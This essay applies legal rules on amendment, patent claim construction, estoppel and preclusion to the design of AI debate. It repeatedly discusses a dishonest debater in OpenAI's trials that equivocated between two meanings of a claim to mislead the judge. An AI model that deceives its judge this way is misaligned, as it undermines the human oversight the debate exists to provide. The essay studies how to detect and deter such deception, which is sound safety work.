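A party can cope with being bound to its case early if the excuses for changing it are generous, as under Rule 15, and with narrow excuses if it has had time to investigate, as under the final pretrial order. Common-law pleading combined an early starting date, narrow excuses and a heavy sanction, so lawyers pleaded the general issue, a blanket denial. The original rule for AI debate has the same combination.

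Modern courts mostly choose a mild sanction, refusing the change and letting the party continue with its original case. A party whose original case is hopeless may still lose as a result, but a party with a sound case does not lose it through one bad move. Parties also have less reason to bait an opponent into a mistake. In an AI debate, a judge could likewise disregard the new argument and decide on the old one, instead of awarding the round to the other side.

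Equivocation is harder to catch with any of these rules than an open change of position, because most of them compare one stated position with another. The insurers in *Harbor* said that the directors had behaved terribly and later that they had behaved properly, so the contradiction was clear from their words. A debater who says throughout that "the displacement of the iceberg increases", but shifts what it means by this, never asks to amend anything. Its opponent would have to get the meaning of the sentence on the record before the debater knew which meaning it would need.

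## How does patent law stop one claim from being used in two senses?

Patent litigation is the closest legal parallel to equivocation in an AI debate. A patent owner has to win two arguments about the same patent claim: that it is valid, which is easier if the claim is read narrowly, and that the defendant infringed it, which is easier if it is read broadly. A judge decides what the claim means, and that meaning applies to both arguments.

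### Why an owner wants two meanings

A patent ends with numbered sentences called claims, which define what the owner can stop others from making, using or selling. A product infringes a claim if it has every feature the claim lists. A claim is invalid if it covers something that already existed or would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. Patent lawyers call existing technology prior art.

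Suppose an inventor holds a patent on "an umbrella whose handle includes a lamp". A rival sells an umbrella with a lamp clipped to the outside of the handle, and the inventor sues. The rival then finds a 1950s catalogue showing an umbrella with a torch strapped to its handle.

If "includes" means that the lamp sits inside the handle, the old umbrella does not invalidate the patent, but the rival does not infringe it. If "includes" means only that the lamp is attached, the rival infringes, but the patent is invalid because the old umbrella had the same feature. The inventor can therefore win only by using the first meaning when the rival attacks the patent and the second when he accuses the rival. The dishonest debater in OpenAI's trials switched between X1 and X2 in the same way.

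### One meaning for both questions

*Patent Claim Construction After Markman* (2002), by the law firm Venable, describes a dispute over a patented system for tracking clothes at a dry cleaner's. Markman, the patent's owner, sued a company whose system tracked invoices, so the case depended on what "inventory" meant. A jury heard an expert explain the term and found infringement, but the trial judge overrode the verdict because the accused system could not track inventory in the patent's sense. The Supreme Court unanimously held in *Markman v. Westview Instruments, Inc.* (1996) that judges decide what a claim means. One of its reasons was uniformity, since juries in different cases could give the same patent different meanings. Judges now usually settle the disputed terms before trial, a step called claim construction.

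The same construction applies to validity and infringement. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, relied on this rule in *Amazon.com, Inc. v. Barnesandnoble.com, Inc.* (2001). It repeated an old warning that an owner may not treat a patent like a "nose of wax", "twisted one way to avoid anticipation and another to find infringement". (Prior art anticipates a claim when it already has every feature the claim lists.)

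Amazon's patent covered ordering an item online with "only a single action", such as one click. On Barnes & Noble's website, a shopper clicked on a book in a menu to open its page, then clicked again to buy it. This was two clicks from the menu but one from the book's page, so the judges had to decide when to start counting. Amazon wanted to start once the shopper had "located" the item, which it took to mean deciding to buy it. The judges rejected this reading because it made the claim's meaning depend on the shopper's state of mind. They concluded from the patent's text that the single action had to come immediately after some display of the item, though not necessarily the first. Barnes & Noble therefore probably infringed.

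That reading was broad enough to cause Amazon trouble. The judges noted that under it, one claim would have covered an ordinary online shopping cart, whose last page lists the item and needs one more click, if the claim had not expressly excluded shopping carts. Barnes & Noble had also pointed to several earlier systems. The judges found that the trial court had misread this prior art, which raised a substantial question about whether the patent was valid, so they lifted the order barring Barnes & Noble from using its feature during the case. Amazon kept its patent, because casting doubt on a patent at that early stage takes less proof than invalidating it at trial.

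The same-reading rule requires less of an opponent than the rules on amendment do. The opponent doesn't have to catch the umbrella inventor in a contradiction, or make him define "includes" before he knows which attack he will face. The inventor can fix the meaning late, because either choice loses half of his case. In the iceberg debate, a debater who explains that "the iceberg" means only the ice would have to keep that meaning in the next step, where it does not show that any water spills. But the opponent must be free to move to that step once the meaning is fixed, which isn't possible in a debate that has already narrowed to the first step.

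### When the judge gets the meaning wrong

An early ruling on a claim's meaning can be wrong, and the parties may then prepare and try the whole case on it. Kimberly Moore's *Markman Eight Years Later* (2005) found that the Federal Circuit had rejected roughly a third of the claim constructions it reviewed. *Informal Deference* (2014), by Jonas Anderson and Peter Menell, reported that the rate had fallen considerably after 2005. Neither figure is the error rate for all constructions, since parties mostly appeal the ones they have some hope of overturning. Still, these were experienced judges with briefs from both sides, so a weak judge in an AI debate could easily do worse.

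The parties can also disagree about the words of a construction. In 2008 the Federal Circuit threw out a jury's verdict because the trial judge had thought the phrase "only if" too plain to need a definition, even though the parties disagreed about whether it allowed exceptions. Judges cannot define every word in every definition, so they have to stop once they have resolved the disagreement that matters to the case.

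Parties can lose the right to object to a definition by not objecting in time. The Federal Circuit's *Little Giant Ladder Systems, LLC v. Tricam Industries, Inc.* (2026) concerned a ladder patent that required a "cavity", which the trial court had defined as "not passing all the way through". The accused ladder had a space more like a tunnel, so it did not infringe. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Affirms Noninfringement Finding in Ladder Patent Dispute* (2026) reports that the patent owner attacked the definition on appeal but had not objected to that phrase in the trial court or in its opening brief. The appeals court refused to rewrite the definition.

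### What the inventor told the Patent Office

An inventor has usually said a good deal about a claim before anyone infringes it. Suppose the umbrella inventor first applied for "a lamp attached to the handle". The Patent Office's examiner refused because of the 1950s umbrella, so the inventor changed the claim to "a bulb enclosed in the handle". The claim's literal words no longer cover the rival's clip-on lamp. But US law also lets a patent owner stop products that differ from the claim only in insubstantial ways, so that a copyist can't escape by making a trivial change. The inventor might therefore argue that a clipped-on lamp is equivalent to an enclosed one.

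Prosecution history estoppel usually defeats that argument ("prosecution" here means applying for a patent). The inventor gave up any claim to attached lamps to get his patent, and he cannot reclaim them in court. Justice Anthony Kennedy set out the modern rule in *Festo Corp. v. Shoketsu Kinzoku Kogyo Kabushiki Co.* (2002). Festo's patents covered a magnetic device for moving objects along a conveyor. While dealing with the Patent Office, Festo had added a pair of sealing rings to its claims and, in one patent, a magnetizable sleeve. A competitor then sold a device with a single sealing ring and a non-magnetizable sleeve.

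The Federal Circuit had ruled that a narrowing amendment gives up every equivalent of the amended feature. Kennedy agreed that any amendment that narrows a claim to meet a requirement for getting a patent can bind the owner, but he rejected the rule that the owner always loses every equivalent. The law protects equivalents because words describe inventions imperfectly. An inventor who first claimed the broader version had the words for it, so he cannot recover it by blaming the limits of language. But his new wording is still imperfect, so the amendment shows what he gave up without defining exactly what the claim still covers.

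Courts therefore presume that the owner gave up everything between the old wording and the new, unless he proves that the equivalent was unforeseeable when he amended, that the reason for the amendment was only tangentially related to it, or that for some other reason nobody could reasonably have expected him to describe it. A handle moulded from a glowing plastic that chemists invented ten years later might be unforeseeable. The reason for the amendment might be tangential to a strip of diodes inside the handle, since the inventor amended the claim to put the light inside and changed "lamp" to "bulb" only in passing. The clip-on lamp fits neither exception. Festo argued that its competitor's aluminium sleeve had been unforeseeable but lost in 2007, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Prosecution History Estoppel's Foreseeability Exception Defined By Original Claim Scope*.

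This is a much better model for concessions in AI debate than automatic defeat. A debater that narrows its claim keeps the narrower claim, and needs a reason only if it later wants to recover part of what it gave up.

### Explanations that bind

The inventor could instead have left the word "includes" in his claim and told the examiner that it meant the lamp was inside the handle. If he said this clearly to get the patent, courts will hold him to it under a rule called prosecution disclaimer. This rule applies when the wording of a claim stays the same but its meaning changes, so it addresses equivocation more directly than estoppel does.

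Courts already applied disclaimer to some statements that owners made to the Patent Office after it had granted a patent. In *Aylus Networks, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2017), the Federal Circuit extended the rule to inter partes review, in which a challenger asks the office to cancel granted claims. Aylus had a patent on sending video and other media to a screen, using one control program on the network and another on the user's device. It sued Apple over AirPlay, and Apple asked the Patent Office to review the patent. Aylus replied that, under the claims in question, "only" the program on the user's device arranged the delivery when everything was connected to the local network. The office declined to review those claims. Aylus later disputed that reading in court, but the judges held it to its earlier statement, and Apple won.

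A disclaimer does not bind the Patent Office in the review where the patent owner makes it. In the Federal Circuit's *CUPP Computing AS v. Trend Micro Inc.* (2022), the owner, CUPP, wanted a narrow reading of its patents because a broad one made them obvious. The patents covered a security processor "different" from a mobile device's own processor, and CUPP argued that "different" meant remote. The judges refused to let owners "shapeshift" their claims by argument. An owner that wants a narrower claim can propose an amendment, which does not apply retroactively and which the Patent Office can check against all the requirements for a patent. For AI debate, this suggests that a debater who announces a convenient meaning halfway through should have to amend the claim openly, and can still be held to the announced meaning in later debates.

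CUPP also relied on an earlier remark to an examiner, but the judges found that the remark could plausibly be read another way. A disclaimer must be "clear and unmistakable", so people who speak vaguely are less bound by what they say, as with admissions in other lawsuits.

The Federal Circuit has recently found disclaimers more readily. *The Federal Circuit Expands Disclaimer of Patent Scope During Prosecution*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes a September 2025 decision that reversed findings of infringement because the trial court had missed a disclaimer. The applicant had not challenged the examiner's view of the claims and had acted consistently with it. Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), reports a case in which an applicant argued that its mirror-like reflector differed from an earlier, merely reflective surface. The examiner rejected the argument and the applicant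 moved on to others without withdrawing it, but it still narrowed the patent.

That is hard on the applicant, who got nothing for the statement. The usual justification is that competitors read these records and design products around them, but debaters have no such audience unless somebody relies on the transcript later. Courts also sometimes misapply disclaimer and narrow a patent wrongly, as a trial court did with a blood pump system patent, according to *Federal Circuit Vacates Non-Infringement Judgment Over Improper Claim Construction* (Anderson, Puknys and Ene, 2025).

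### Should the challenger also have to choose?

A company accused of infringement may want a patent claim read broadly at the Patent Office, to show that the claim covers prior art, and narrowly in court, to show that its product does not infringe. The law firm Steptoe's *Pick a Lane* reports that one challenger, Revvo, adopted the patent owner's reading in its Patent Office petition while arguing for narrower ones in court. In November 2025 John Squires, the director of the Patent Office, ruled that such a challenger must at least explain why it needs both positions, according to IPWatchdog's *Squires Tells PTAB That Petitioner's Inconsistent Claim Constructions Must Be Explained* (2025).

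Squires has applied the rule strictly. He found it insufficient for Tesla to explain that a Patent Office review doesn't allow the argument that a claim is too unclear to be valid, according to IPWatchdog's *'Informative' Director Review Decision Expands on Approach to Petitioner's Inconsistent Claim Constructions* (2025). In June 2026 he turned away five Apple petitions over unexplained contradictions, as Cordrey (2026) reports in *Inconsistent Claim Constructions in District Court and the PTAB Doom Apple's IPRs*.

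The case for binding challengers is weaker than the case for binding owners. The umbrella inventor needs a single reading on which his patent is both valid and infringed. The rival can consistently say that the patent is invalid if "includes" is read broadly and not infringed if it is read narrowly. An honest debater answers equivocation the same way, by showing that the argument fails on each reading. A rule that made the debater choose one reading would take away its best reply. Squires's rule allows a challenger to argue on both readings if it says openly that it is arguing in the alternative, but the Tesla decision suggests that this allowance may be limited.

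### Pinning down the theory of infringement

Even after a judge has decided what a claim means, the patent owner can still change its account of how the accused product fits the claim. The federal court in Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, adopted rules to limit this. Soon after the case began, the owner had to serve infringement contentions, including a chart showing where each element of the claim appeared in the product. The umbrella inventor's chart might match "handle" to the curved grip, "lamp" to the light, and "includes" to the clip. The accused company then had to identify the prior art it relied on and chart it against the claim. Each side had a limited chance to revise its contentions after the judge's ruling on what the claims meant, and any other change needed good cause.

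The Federal Circuit's *O2 Micro International Limited v. Monolithic Power Systems, Inc.* (2006) upheld these rules. O2 Micro's patent covered a circuit that powers the lamp behind a laptop screen and controls some of its switches "only if" a feedback signal exceeds a threshold. Over the case, O2 Micro offered three theories of which signal and threshold in Monolithic's circuit matched this phrase:

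- In April 2002 it relied on a measurement of the lamp's current, and it kept to this theory in its final contentions in January 2003.
- In May 2003 it proposed a safety feature that stops the switches when the lamp burns out or comes loose. It said it had understood this feature only after questioning Monolithic's chief engineer in February.
- In August 2003, facing a ruling without a trial, it turned to the voltage levels of normal operation. Its experts said that this theory was identical to the first.

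The trial court refused to allow the second theory because O2 Micro had waited almost three months after the engineer's testimony. It also excluded the late expert evidence for the third theory, and O2 Micro lost. The Federal Circuit agreed that new evidence excuses a change only if the party acts on it diligently. It said the rules are meant to prevent a "shifting sands" approach, and that contentions would mean little if parties could delay acting on new information. But it warned that making contentions final before the parties had exchanged evidence might conflict with the Federal Rules.

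Nobody decided whether the burnt-out-lamp theory was correct, so the rule may have made O2 Micro lose a good claim. Some courts are more forgiving. Winston & Strawn's *Motion to Amend Final Infringement Contentions Granted* (2020) describes a court that also weighed how important the change was, how much it would hurt the opponent and whether extra time would cure the harm. The rules quoted in *ATEN v. Uniclass* let a party revise its contentions when the judge adopts a claim construction the party did not propose. AI debate could make the same exception, so that a debater that loses an argument about what a word means can restate its case using the judge's definition.

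Support for contention rules comes mostly from judges' experience, not from measurements of the rules' effects. Lawyers can easily blunt the rules by drafting vaguely. The umbrella inventor could write in the chart that the rival's handle "includes a lamp, as shown in the photograph", add that any difference is insubstantial, and reserve the right to say more later. Under the Northern California rules, owners are supposed to be as specific as possible, and a judge can reject a chart that merely repeats the claim. But then the parties have to argue about whether the chart was specific enough, much as English litigants did about their pleadings after 1834.

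## What binds a party once a question has been decided?

A party may win one case on one version of the facts and then try to argue a different version in the next. Courts use two kinds of rule against this. Judicial estoppel bars a party from contradicting a position it earlier persuaded a court to accept. Preclusion makes the court's decision itself binding in later cases.

### The middle of the river

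The leading case on judicial estoppel, the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), concerns a change in the meaning given to an unchanged phrase. In 1740, King George II set the states' boundary along the Piscataqua River at the "Middle of the River". In the 1970s, the states disputed lobster fishing rights in the sea beyond the harbour. To find where the sea boundary began, they agreed that the king's words meant the middle of the main shipping channel. An official appointed by the Court to study the history preferred the geographic middle, but the Court accepted the states' reading and wrote it into a judgment in 1977.

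In 2000 New Hampshire sued over the stretch of river further inland. It now argued that "Middle of the River" meant the river's main branch, and that the boundary therefore ran along the Maine shore. That reading would give New Hampshire the whole river, including an island with a naval shipyard.

The Court dismissed the case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that three considerations usually guide the decision:

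- whether the party's later position is clearly inconsistent with its earlier one
- whether the party persuaded a court to accept the earlier position
- whether the party would gain an unfair advantage, or do its opponent unfair harm, if the court let it change

She added that these are not rigid requirements, but all of them counted against New Hampshire. Neither reading it had offered in the 1970s put the line on the Maine shore. The Court had adopted one of those readings in a settlement that both states called "in the best interest of each State". New Hampshire now wanted more territory at Maine's expense.

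New Hampshire replied that it had agreed to the 1977 judgment without thoroughly examining the history. Ginsburg accepted that a court might excuse a position that a party took through "inadvertence or mistake". But New Hampshire had researched the phrase in the 1970s, when the colonial records it now cited were already available. It also had good reason to look, since a boundary at the Maine shore would have given it hundreds or even thousands more acres. Posner's test in the *Harbor* insurance case would have led to the same answer, because New Hampshire had no information that it could not have found earlier.

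Maine had also argued that preclusion barred the suit, but the Court left that argument aside. The 1977 judgment had fixed only the boundary at sea, so it was at least doubtful that the judgment had decided anything about the river. The Court barred the suit because of what New Hampshire had said to obtain that judgment. Ginsburg wrote that the Court could not read the phrase "to mean two different things along the same boundary line". The equivocation was easy to prove because the states had defined the phrase in writing and the Court had adopted their definition. Nobody in OpenAI's iceberg debate had written down a definition of "displacement".

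### Why it matters that the party won

Before 2001, courts disagreed about whether judicial estoppel could apply to a party whose first position had not succeeded. *A New Framework for Judicial Estoppel* (Coale, 1999) found that most federal appeals courts applied it only if an earlier court had adopted the position. Others applied it to any party that was "playing fast and loose with the courts", even one that had lost the first case.

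The success requirement seems right. Suppose a driver sues a delivery company for overtime, saying she was its employee, and the court finds that she was an independent contractor. She then sues under a law that protects contractors. She has misled no court and has accepted the first court's answer. If the second court held her to her original position, she would lose both cases, although one of her positions must be correct.

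What counts as success is less clear. Coale reports that courts generally did not count a settlement, because no judge adopts what the parties said before settling. Some judges thought that a party also wins when its opponent surrenders. New Hampshire had settled too, but in the 1970s the Court had specifically approved the agreement's treatment of the facts and the law.

Courts have also struggled to say how inconsistent two positions must be for estoppel to apply. One formula required them to be "mutually exclusive", so estoppel did not apply if a court could reconcile them. Critics found this ad hoc. Coale suggests borrowing from the law of judicial admissions. A court would ask how the earlier statement would affect the second case if it counted as an admission there.

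A more basic objection is that the second position may be the true one. A federal appeals court rejected the whole doctrine for this reason in 1956. It reasoned that courts had better remedies for false statements than the "suppression of truth in the future", and that a jury could weigh the contradiction as evidence. This objection is stronger in AI debate than in a courtroom, because a court also has to protect its own authority, while the only purpose of an AI debate is to find the right answer. A rule that silences a debater who has moved from a false claim to a true one works against that purpose.

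### Must the party have acted in bad faith?

Bankruptcy has produced many of the disputes over intent. People who file for bankruptcy must list what they own, including any right to sue, under penalty of perjury. Some leave a claim off the list and later sue on it. Many courts treat the omission as a statement that the claim does not exist, and they dismiss the lawsuit because it contradicts the filing. One appeals court defended this practice, saying that it "raises the cost of lying".

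Thomas Keathley was partway through a five-year plan to repay all his debts without interest when a construction company's driver hit him in August 2021. He told his bankruptcy lawyer he meant to sue, but neither of them told the bankruptcy court. In March 2023 the company asked the judge to dismiss the injury case because of the omission. Keathley immediately corrected his bankruptcy filing and said he had thought telling his lawyer was enough.

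The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, excused such omissions only if the debtor did not know the facts behind the claim or had no possible motive to hide it. Keathley knew a truck had hit him, and he had a possible motive because he might have had to pay interest if his creditors had known about the lawsuit. He therefore lost, although one of the judges who ruled against him saw evidence of an honest mistake.

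In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling in *Keathley v. Buddy Ayers Construction, Inc* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that a court must consider all the circumstances of the omission. The Fifth Circuit's test was too rigid because it excluded all other evidence of an honest mistake, and too broad because debtors nearly always know what happened to them and could nearly always gain by keeping quiet. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Keathley's omission was honest.

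They also left open whether estoppel requires bad faith. Keathley argued that it does, since the doctrine is aimed at parties who change position deliberately. One counterargument is that two contradictory rulings damage confidence in the courts whatever the party intended. Justice Elena Kagan raised a version of this point at the hearing, according to *Keathley v. Buddy Ayers Construction* by Kuney, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting Keathley.

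Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing separately, objected that dismissing Keathley's case hurt his creditors, whom the disclosure rules protect and who could have shared in any money he won. The dismissal benefited the company, although his omission had never misled it. The bankruptcy court could instead have fined him or changed his repayment plan. AI developers could similarly take reward away from a debater that contradicts itself while leaving the judge free to accept its answer.

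Two other justices, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, doubted that federal courts have any authority to apply judicial estoppel. They noted that the Supreme Court had apparently enforced it only once, against New Hampshire. Thomas thought an older doctrine, equitable estoppel, might explain that case equally well. Equitable estoppel protects only an opponent who relied on the earlier statement and was harmed as a result.

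The justices assumed for the sake of argument that judicial estoppel applied, and every federal appeals court still recognises the doctrine in some form, so a bankruptcy columnist quoted by Kuney goes too far in writing that the Court "may have killed" it. But Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Eases Path for Debtors Who Omit Bankruptcy Claims* (2026) reports that practitioners see no defined standard in its place, and a comment in the National Law Review warns that debtors may now have less reason to disclose what they own.

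The Fifth Circuit's test would be useless in AI debate because every debater has an incentive to win and can read its own earlier statements, so knowledge and motive are always present in honest and dishonest debaters alike. A judge would need evidence that differs between the two, such as whether the debater announced the change before its opponent pointed it out. Even this evidence is imperfect, since Keathley spoke up only after the company's motion, which fits both concealment and an honest misunderstanding.

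### Barring a dispute and barring a question

Preclusion depends on what a court decided, unlike judicial estoppel, which depends on what a party said. Claim preclusion stops the parties from suing again over the same dispute, and it covers everything they raised or could have raised the first time. Issue preclusion stops them from reopening a particular question, even in a new dispute, if they actually contested it, the court decided it, and the judgment depended on the answer.

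Suppose a bakery rents a shop under a lease that makes the landlord responsible for "the structure". A pipe bursts and ruins the bakery's flour. The bakery sues for the price of the flour, and the landlord argues that pipes are not part of the structure. The court decides that they are, and the bakery wins.

A month later the bakery sues again, this time over an oven ruined by the same flood. Claim preclusion bars this suit even though nobody mentioned the oven in the first case, because the bakery could have included it then.

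The next year a different pipe bursts and ruins more flour. This is a new dispute, so the bakery may sue. Issue preclusion stops the landlord from arguing again that "the structure" does not include pipes, because he fought over that question and lost, and the first judgment depended on it. He may still argue that the bakery's own plumber broke the second pipe.

If he had conceded responsibility for the first flood and disputed only the price of the flour, he could still contest the meaning of "structure" in a later case, because the parties would not have argued about it in the first. If the judge had remarked in passing that the wiring was also part of the structure, that remark would not bind him in a later case about a fire, because he would have had no reason to dispute it in a case about water, or to appeal.

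Issue preclusion comes closest of these rules to fixing a word's meaning across a series of AI debates. But it applies only if the judge has decided what the word means, and a judge who only names a winner has not done so.

### Strangers to the first case

For a long time, a person could rely on a judgment only if it would have bound them had it gone the other way. A party that lost on an issue could therefore fight it again against a new opponent. The Supreme Court began to abandon this rule in 1971, in a case about a patent owner who had lost a ruling on validity and then sued somebody else. If a court fairly rules that the umbrella inventor's patent is invalid, he can no longer enforce it against another umbrella maker.

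The U.S. Supreme Court's *Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore* (1979) let a plaintiff use an earlier decision in the same way. A shareholder accused Parklane of issuing a misleading statement about a merger. Before his case came to trial, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued over the same statement, and a judge found it misleading after a four-day trial. The shareholder asked his own court to treat as settled that the statement was misleading. The justices agreed, although he still had to prove that it had harmed him and by how much.

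Justice Potter Stewart saw that this could encourage plaintiffs to wait. A shareholder who stays out of the first case can use the result if the company loses and ignore it if the company wins, because a court may not bind someone who has never had a hearing. Stewart therefore left the decision to trial judges, and told them to refuse when the plaintiff could easily have joined the first case or when preclusion would be unfair to the defendant. He gave several examples of unfairness:

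- The defendant had little reason to fight the first case. One airline did not appeal a judgment of $35,000 and then faced a suit for more than $7 million.
- The defendant had already won other cases on the same question.
- The second case offers procedures, such as better access to witnesses, that could easily change the result.

None of these applied to Parklane. The regulator's accusations were serious, and the company could foresee that shareholders would sue if the regulator won.

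### Defences that a party left out

Claim preclusion forces a plaintiff to bring its whole dispute at once, but whether it should also force a defendant to raise every defence at once is less settled. Lucky Brand fought for some twenty years with Marcel Fashions, which owned the trademark "Get Lucky". In a 2003 settlement, Marcel gave up certain claims. Lucky Brand did not press the settlement as a defence in the next lawsuit, which it lost. When Marcel sued again in 2011, Lucky Brand did rely on the settlement, and an appeals court ruled that it was too late.

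The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in 2020. Justice Sotomayor wrote that a court may bar a defence only if it meets the requirements of issue preclusion or claim preclusion (Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland in Lucky Brand Trademark Fight Knocks Out 'Defense Preclusion' Doctrine*, 2020). Issue preclusion did not apply because the parties had never litigated the settlement's effect to a decision, and claim preclusion did not apply because the new suit concerned different trademarks and conduct. Claim preclusion generally does not reach later conduct because the facts change over time (MBHB, *Supreme Court Rules That Lucky Brand Is Not Precluded*, 2020).

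A defendant may also have innocent reasons to leave out a defence. The amount at stake may be too small to justify the expense, or the evidence may be hard to get. Both reasons appear in an 1877 case listed among the authorities in Midpage's summary of *Lucky Brand Dungarees, Inc. v. Marcel Fashions Group, Inc* (2020). If defendants permanently lost any defence they left out of a small case, they would have to argue every small case as though it were a large one.

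The justices did not decide whether a court may ever bar an omitted defence when the two suits involve the same claim, as La Belle notes in *Court unanimously reverses 2nd Circuit on "defense preclusion"* (2020). The argument for such a bar is that it would spare everyone another round. In AI debate, however, it would punish debaters for being brief, because each side has a few hundred characters and has to omit most of what it could say.

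### How preclusion raises the stakes

Preclusion changes how hard the parties fight, and whether they fight at all. Kobayashi and Parker (2000), in *Civil Procedure*, a survey of the economics of litigation, model a defendant who faces two plaintiffs one after the other, in cases that turn on the same question. A case goes to trial when the least the plaintiff would accept exceeds the most the defendant would pay. If both sides agree on the odds, the first case goes to trial when

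(1 − P) × G − P × L > C

Here P is the plaintiff's chance of winning, and C is the parties' combined cost of a trial. G is what the defendant gains in the second case by winning the first, and L is what it loses in the second case by losing the first. The first plaintiff has no interest in the second case. If there is no preclusion and the first result has no influence as a precedent, G and L are both zero. The left side is then zero, so the parties settle to save the cost of a trial.

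If each case has 100 at stake and even odds, the defendant's expected loss in the second case is 50 before the first trial. When the second plaintiff may use the first plaintiff's win, as in *Parklane*, a defendant that loses the first case is certain to lose 100 in the second. Its expected loss there rises from 50 to 100, so L is 50. If the defendant wins the first case, the second plaintiff starts afresh and the expected loss stays at 50, so G is zero. The left side becomes −25, which moves the parties towards settlement.

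Suppose instead that the defendant may use its own first win against the second plaintiff. A win now saves it the 50 it expected to lose, so G is 50, and L is zero. The left side becomes +25, which moves them towards trial. With trial costs of 10 for each side, the first case looks like this:

| Rule | Defendant's expected loss over both cases if it loses the first | If it wins the first | Most it would pay to settle the first | Least the plaintiff would accept |
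|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preclusion | 150 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Second plaintiff may use a first win | 200 | 50 | 85 | 40 |
| Defendant may use a first win | 150 | 0 | 35 | 40 |

The parties can find a price that suits both in every row except the last. Courts do not allow the rule in that row, because it would bind a plaintiff who has never had a hearing.

Either form of preclusion raises the amount the defendant has at stake in the first case from 100 to 150, while the first plaintiff still has only 100 at stake. The defendant therefore bargains harder and spends more on the first trial, which lowers the plaintiff's chance of winning. For this reason, Kobayashi and Parker consider the overall effect on the size of settlements unclear.

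A simple contest shows how much this can matter. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If both sides have 100 at stake, each does best to spend 25 and has a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant has 150 at stake instead, it spends 36 and the plaintiff 24, so the plaintiff's chance falls to 40%. If the first plaintiff's claim is worth only 10, but a win would also protect the defendant in the second case, the defendant has 60 at stake and the plaintiff's chance falls to one in seven. If the defendant wins, the second plaintiff loses a claim worth 100 because of a trial that the first plaintiff had little reason to fight. Kobayashi and Parker warn of more legal errors under such a rule for the same reason.

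Settlement has no counterpart in a zero-sum debate, because no compromise leaves both debaters better off and they save no legal fees by stopping early. The higher stakes do carry over. If the answer to one sub-claim settled two debates worth 100 each, each debater would have 200 at stake. In the contest above, each would spend 50 instead of 25, and the odds would stay even. That contest leaves out the merits, so it cannot show whether the extra effort would help the honest side. It also assumes that a debater cares about the later debate. A system rewarded only for the current debate would have no reason to try harder.

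Errors can spread regardless of what the debaters care about. Stewart borrowed an example from the law professor Brainerd Currie, in which 50 passengers injured in a railway collision sue one at a time. The railroad wins the first 25 cases and loses the next, and it would be unfair if the remaining 24 passengers then won automatically. Suppose the railroad was not at fault, and each jury independently has a 10% chance of finding that it was. If each case is tried separately, the railroad wrongly pays about 5 passengers on average. If its first loss decides all the later cases, it wins about 9 cases on average and wrongly pays the other 41 passengers.

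Stewart's safeguard against conflicting judgments prevents most of this damage, but it fails if the first jury makes the mistake, because no earlier verdict exists to contradict it. All 50 passengers may then collect. A dishonest debater that won the first debate on a sub-claim by equivocation would have the same protection in every later debate that relied on the result.

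## How does the freedom to amend change what parties do?

Economists judge a procedural rule by its direct costs, which are the time and money that the parties and the court spend on a case, and its error costs, which are the harm that wrong decisions cause. In *The Economics of Civil Procedure*, a survey of the field, Klerman (2015) describes the aim as minimizing the sum of the two. The idea comes from a 1973 article by Richard Posner, who later decided *Harbor* as a judge.

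Posner liked easy pleading rules because they stop a party from losing a good case through its lawyer's oversight. But the same rules let a party with a bad case try one version after another, which costs everyone money and gives the court more chances to make a mistake. In AI debate, repeated attempts use computing and the judge's time, and they give the judge more chances to reach a wrong verdict. In training, a wrong verdict also rewards whatever produced it.

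### A second try is an option

A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something later at a fixed price. It has value because the holder can learn more before deciding whether to buy. *The Incentive to Sue* (Cornell 1990) applies this idea to lawsuits. Suppose a plaintiff must spend 20 to question the other side's witnesses and another 40 to go to trial. The witnesses' answers are equally likely to make her case worth 100 or nothing. If she had to commit to a trial at the start, she would expect to win 50 and spend 60, so she would not sue. But if she can drop the case after hearing the witnesses, she spends the 40 only when she will win 100. This gives her an average gain of 30, or 10 after subtracting the 20 spent on questioning, so she would sue.

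The right to sue is worth even more when a good outcome is less likely but larger, and the average stays the same. If the witnesses have a one in four chance of making the case worth 200, and otherwise make it worth nothing, the average is still 50, but the right to sue is now worth 20.

Grundfest and Huang (2006), in *The Unexpected Value of Litigation*, added settlement talks to this approach. They found that any lawsuit that would lose money if taken to trial can still be a credible threat, provided the information yet to come is uncertain enough. Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, dispute a related claim, that a plaintiff can extract a settlement from such a suit just by spreading its costs over several stages. They argue that the claim depends on an unusual bargaining procedure and fails when the parties take turns making offers. Their objection concerns staged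 costs and leaves Cornell's point about learning largely intact.

The right to amend gives a party an option to switch theories rather than an option to quit. Suppose a party has several independent theories, each with a 30% chance of persuading the court. If the court holds it to one, it wins 30% of the time. If it can try two in turn, it loses only when both fail, so it wins 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time, a gain of 21 percentage points. With five theories, it wins 83% of the time. A party with a sound case that wins 90% of the time gains only nine points from an equally good second theory.

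One extra try does not always favor the weaker side, though. A second theory adds nine percentage points for a party whose theories each have a 10% chance, the same as it adds to a sound case with a 90% chance. Many extra tries do favor the weaker side, because a party with ten such theories wins 65% of the time, while the sound case can never gain more than ten points. Rule 15 allows one amendment without permission and then requires reasons, so it helps the weaker side much less than an unlimited right would.

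These figures assume that the judge forgets each failure. A judge who has seen four theories fail should be harder to convince with the fifth. If each failure halves the next theory's chance, a party with five theories, the first of which has a 30% chance, wins 48% of the time instead of 83%. That supports Posner's instruction in *Harbor* that the jury should see the insurers' original complaint. Letting the judge see abandoned versions removes much of the value of the option to amend, without forbidding amendment.

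### The 21-day escape from Rule 11

A plaintiff in federal court can drop a case without permission until the defendant answers. Kobayashi and Parker point out that once a plaintiff wants to give up, the defendant is glad to let her, but she may have sued because she expected quitting to be easy.

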